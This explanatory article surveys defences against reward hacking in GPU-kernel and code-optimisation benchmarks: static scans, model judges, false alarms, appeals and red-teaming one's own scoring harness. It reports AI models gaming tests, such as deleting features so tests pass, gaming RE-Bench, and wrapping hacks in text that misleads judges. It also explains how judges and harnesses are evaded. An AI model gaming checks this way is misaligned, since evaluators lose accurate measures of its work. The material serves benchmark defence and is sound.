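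Text matching is easy to evade and can raise false alarms, for instance when a forbidden name appears in a comment. Parsing the code first avoids false alarms from comments because the rule then applies to actual calls. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests kernels for several kinds of chip, uses such a scan as its first check. Its checks stopped 13 shortcut submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. Neither kind of scan works on the ready-made machine code that Lin and colleagues found disguised as text.

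A blanket rule can also misjudge a library call, because whether the call is cheating depends on the task. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) compares two tasks that involve the same library routine for addition. The first asks for a custom addition kernel, so calling the routine is cheating. The second asks for a custom matrix multiplication and explicitly allows the routine for a small final step. Banning the routine everywhere would reject honest work on the second task, and permitting it everywhere would accept cheating on the first.

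Li and colleagues therefore test suspicious code before deciding whether to reject it. Their tool replaces the suspect routine's output with random noise of a similar size and runs the candidate again. If the final answer changes by more than 0.1%, the candidate depends on that routine, and the task's written rules determine whether that is allowed. Some programs call NVIDIA's libraries without going through PyTorch, so the tool also checks the kernels that ran against a list of 23,666 names from those libraries.

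### Model judges

A model judge can recognise a shortcut that no rule describes. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a training system that runs a lightweight code analysis first and calls the judge only on programs that pass. The judge's instructions list known kinds of gaming and include an "unknown" category for new ones.

GSO's HackDetector, from November 2025, is one of the best-documented judges for timing tasks. As *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* explains, the detector collects the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and short criteria for telling improvement from gaming for each program. GPT-5 then reviews this material several times independently, giving a verdict with reasons each time. The detector adopts the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a confidence score, so four votes out of five give 80%.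 The developers tuned the criteria by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

The expert's patch helps the judge notice missing features. In one case, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file. The tests passed because none of them tried to save one, but the expert's patch had kept the feature. Once a judge has found such a case, the designer can add a test for the deleted feature to catch the same deletion without a judge.

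The hack rate that HackDetector measured fell from 30% to 18% when only hacks that passed the correctness tests counted, and to between 1% and 5% when they also had to meet GSO's speed target. A benchmark that gives credit for any speedup above 1× would not have the protection of that target. When Shetty and Jain removed credit for the remaining hacks, o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

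Voting removes only random mistakes. If each of five verdicts had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the five verdicts come from the same model reading the same criteria. If the criteria are ambiguous, all five may be wrong in the same way, and the confidence score will be 100%.

Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that model judges from two companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. A person also labeled 23 of the cases where the judges agreed, and reached the same verdict in only 18. The team deliberately chose difficult cases for people to label, so the judges' overall accuracy is probably higher than that.

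Judges do best on small, clear tasks. On *EvilGenie*'s unambiguous programming problems, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no hacks that the team knew of. Many judges made mistakes on a problem with a faulty test, and the team expects judging to be harder in large codebases. Optimising a real library, as in GSO, is closer to that harder setting.

The candidate's author can also influence the judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate on hacks surrounded by explanatory text. The harness can remove comments and explanations before the judge reads the code.

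Some judges read the record of an agent's actions as well as its final program. This can reveal an agent copying a known solution or rerunning a test until it gets a lucky time. But *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a judge can't find a flaw that leaves no trace in the record, such as a mistake in the scoring code. Its human graders reasonably disagreed about which runs broke the rules, so human labels are an imperfect standard for measuring a judge.

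### Two judges and 453 fast kernels

The audit by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a judge still has to review after better baselines and hidden tests are in place. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read all 453 kernels that still counted as fast, along with the reference and the measured speedup.

| Verdict | Kernels | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 | Four were gaming and two were legitimate |
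| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 | Mostly arguable differences in rare cases, such as undefined values |
| Only Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 | Incorrect simplifications, with errors too small for the tests to reject |
| Neither flagged it | 405 | Legitimate |

Four cases in 453 is 0.9%, but the true number of invalid kernels is probably higher. The team describes the eight kernels that only Sonnet 4.6 flagged as mathematically wrong, and does not report checking by hand the 405 that neither judge flagged. Requiring both judges to agree kept false alarms down to two but discarded those eight. A designer who has time to review 48 kernels should look at every one that either judge flagged.

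The two false alarms, on the kernels limited to 64 channels and to vectors of length 128, happened because the judges were instructed to check that each kernel worked for sizes beyond those in the test. To avoid such errors, judges need to be given the same rules as the model whose code they review.

Even the four confirmed cases were not equally serious. One kernel used a constant in place of a step that rescales a list of numbers, which is right for typical data but wrong for some unusual data. Another, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline, replaced random starting values with zeros and ran only 1.02× as fast as the baseline. For all four tasks, they then removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels, none of which repeated the problem. Doing this for the whole benchmark would require writing a new description of the inputs for every task.

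The team also suggests that a judge model would be better used to read each kernel, work out how it might fail and write inputs to test that weakness. The harness would then reject a kernel for giving a wrong answer, which is much easier to defend than rejecting it on a model's opinion.

### KernelGuard in live competitions

KernelGuard combines several of these checks. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, a 2026 workshop paper by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes its use in three contests to optimise kernels for AMD chips. The system applies fixed rules, the initial set written by experts, and checks for times below a cautious estimate of the fastest the hardware allows. A model judge with access to tools also investigates submissions. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, the finding becomes a new fixed rule, so the system can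 catch later copies of the exploit without running the judge again.

Over 32 days, the contests received 182,798 submissions. Before the organisers added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were hacks.

The fall is far too large to be chance, but KernelGuard may not have caused all of it. The contests had no comparison group, and participants may have behaved differently late in a contest for other reasons. One agent can also send hundreds of copies of the same exploit, so the rate could have fallen considerably because a few participants left. Neither figure includes undetected hacks. If some participants switched from crude exploits to subtle ones, the measured rate would fall by more than the real one.

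Turning a judge's findings into rules is also risky, because a mistaken rule affects every later program that matches it, while a judge's mistake affects only one. New rules therefore need the same test on honest programs as any other defence. SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* describes the public version of the detector, which can test its rules against cases that people have already reviewed. It also has a strict setting for review, which catches more hacks and presumably raises more false alarms.

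### False alarms and appeals

Existing checks reject honest work fairly often. Li and colleagues tested six of them on 716 kernels. Of the 172 kernels that passed the team's own audit, each check rejected 9 to 21, a false alarm rate of 5.2% to 12.2%. The checks were also too lenient. Of the kernels that each check accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit. The team built some of the kernels to test particular faults, so that share is a poor estimate of how often ordinary submissions are invalid.

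False alarms matter more as gaming becomes rarer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of gamed programs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 submissions at three gaming rates, which come from GSO and from the AMD contests before and after KernelGuard.

| Share of submissions that are gamed | Gamed programs flagged | Honest programs flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
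|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 3.45% | 310 | 97 | 24% |
| 0.37% | 33 | 100 | 75% |

The judge is equally accurate in each row, but in the last row, three out of four flags are false. Once a benchmark has discouraged gaming, reviewers should therefore look more closely at a flagged result before concluding that it was gamed.

*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is a participant's account of a false alarm in METR's public challenge to write a fast prefix-sum kernel. Claude judged the entries. The participant added a common tuning setting to a working kernel. In its written review, Claude called the result legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system labelled it reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. The flagged version was slightly slower than the participant's earlier one, so there was no suspicious speedup to explain.

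This is one side of one incident, and the contradiction suggests a fault in how the system turned the review into a decision, not in Claude's reading of the code. It is still a good reason to show participants why a submission was rejected, because nobody could have spotted the contradiction without the written review. The participant also points out that people who fear a false alarm may avoid legitimate optimisations. The benchmark would then partly measure whether a program looks suspicious.

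Timing benchmarks could copy the review policy of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, an agent judge reads every successful run, and submitters can challenge its findings. A run that exploited a loophole scores zero. If the submitters themselves gave their agent an unfair advantage, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission. One team had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, which no judge could have found by reading the agent's final answers.

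For an appeal to be fair, the organisers must have published the rule before the submission, and they must say which rule the program broke and show the evidence. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. A third outcome besides pass and fail also helps. Li and colleagues leave a kernel undecided when the evidence is incomplete. When they used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved one for only 62 of them, and at most two of those 62 were unsafe. The six existing checks approved kernels for 40% to 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

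### Attacking the benchmark before release

Reviewing results finds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should attack their own benchmarks first. Its tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent map the places where the scoring code relies on something the candidate controls, look for flaws there and build a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run, and it must go through the benchmark's official entry point.

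Wang and colleagues ran it on ten popular benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing and computer use. It found 219 flaws and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. They also provide a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers who want to check by hand.

Finding flaws is only half of the job, because a patch can break the benchmark for honest programs. Zhong and colleagues use three roles to prevent this:

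1. **Attack.** A model tries to earn a high score without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and can see why earlier ones failed.
2. **Patch.** Another model edits the harness to block the successful attack.
3. **Confirm.** An honest solution runs on the patched harness. If it fails, the harness returns to its previous version, and the patching model sees what went wrong.

The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or reaches a round limit. On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash attacked and patched the harness for all 100 single-operation tasks. The attacker could read the harness, and a patch written for one task could spread to the others.

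The team then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the finished harness on one task. They gave the model 15 exploit strategies from public reports, which it turned into 133 attacks. The table also shows the results without each of the two aids.

| How the team prepared the harness | Known attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No patches | 62% |
| Attacker could not read the harness, patches not shared | 52% |
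| Attacker could not read the harness, patches shared | 6% |
| Attacker could read the harness, patches not shared | 2% |
| Attacker could read the harness, patches shared | 0% |

Sharing helped because all the tasks use the same harness. Every patch in the tested version came from work on another task. The result also suggests that a designer doesn't need the strongest model to find most flaws, provided the attacker can read the code.

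The 0% success rate has limits. An attack counted as a success only if it reached a speedup of at least 12×, so a false speedup of 3.88×, like the one on GPU MODE's contest, would have counted as a failed attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made 49 attacks without any hints, and none succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The attacker that could read the harness was still finding new exploits when the team stopped the process after 14 rounds.

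On KernelBench, the check used the reference solution instead of honest solutions written by a model, so it missed the patch that blocked the standard way of loading GPU code. At one point the patching model tested the patch on a normal solution, noticed the fault and narrowed the patch, but in the next round it copied the broader version back from another task.

On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, a model did write the honest solutions, but the method worked less well. The success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known attacks and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. One honest solution per round can't represent every legitimate approach, so each patch also needs testing on the designer's varied set of honest programs. It needs testing on every old attack too, because later versions aren't always safer.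 In the KernelBench test, after the team relaxed the patches, known attacks succeeded 17% of the time on the harness from the second round but 41% on the one from the fifth.

### Publishing the harness or hiding it

Publishing a harness lets other people find its faults and check its results. Because contributors could read and run the code, nataliakokoromyti could propose a fix for the 15-call timer, and another contributor could show that the fix distorted a legitimate kernel's time. *KernelBot*, the platform behind GPU MODE's contests, is open source and publishes every submission after a contest ends, so anyone can look for exploits that the organisers missed.

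Publishing how a benchmark works also helps attackers. METR suspected that showing o3 the scoring function had encouraged it to game RE-Bench, and the attackers in Zhong and colleagues' experiment did better when they could read the harness. Gao and colleagues compromise by publishing the principles behind their defences but not what triggers each check.

Hiding those details buys some time, but a model can guess many of them, and an outsider can't tell whether a hidden check is fair. A designer should therefore assume that attackers know how the harness works, and keep secret only what can change from one round to the next:

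| Publish | Keep hidden until the round ends |
|---|---|
| The harness, the baseline and the scoring formula | Input values, hidden sizes and random seeds |
| The list of forbidden practices | Which runs get extra checks |
| The judge's criteria and the reason for each rejection | The test cases used to measure the judge's accuracy |

Terminal-Bench plans to publish its judge so that people can check their work before submitting it, which should prevent some honest mistakes. But this also lets a dishonest submitter keep revising a cheating submission until the judge misses it. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of catching each version, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will get past it. The designer can publish the criteria and a practice judge, then use a different model for the official review.

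Organisers could change hidden inputs to favour one entry. To rule this out, they can publish a SHA-256 digest of the inputs before the round begins and release the inputs when it ends. Anyone can then check that the released inputs match the digest. Entrants can practise on the released inputs, so the next round needs new ones.

Readers also need to know which checks a published result has passed. KernelBench's developers say they do not inspect or endorse results from people who use their code, and practice varies widely elsewhere. In a list of kernel-writing systems from November 2026, *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes one that relies on people to enforce its rules, one that adds rules after failures, and one that relies on a test harness written by a language model. It found no stated defence for several others.
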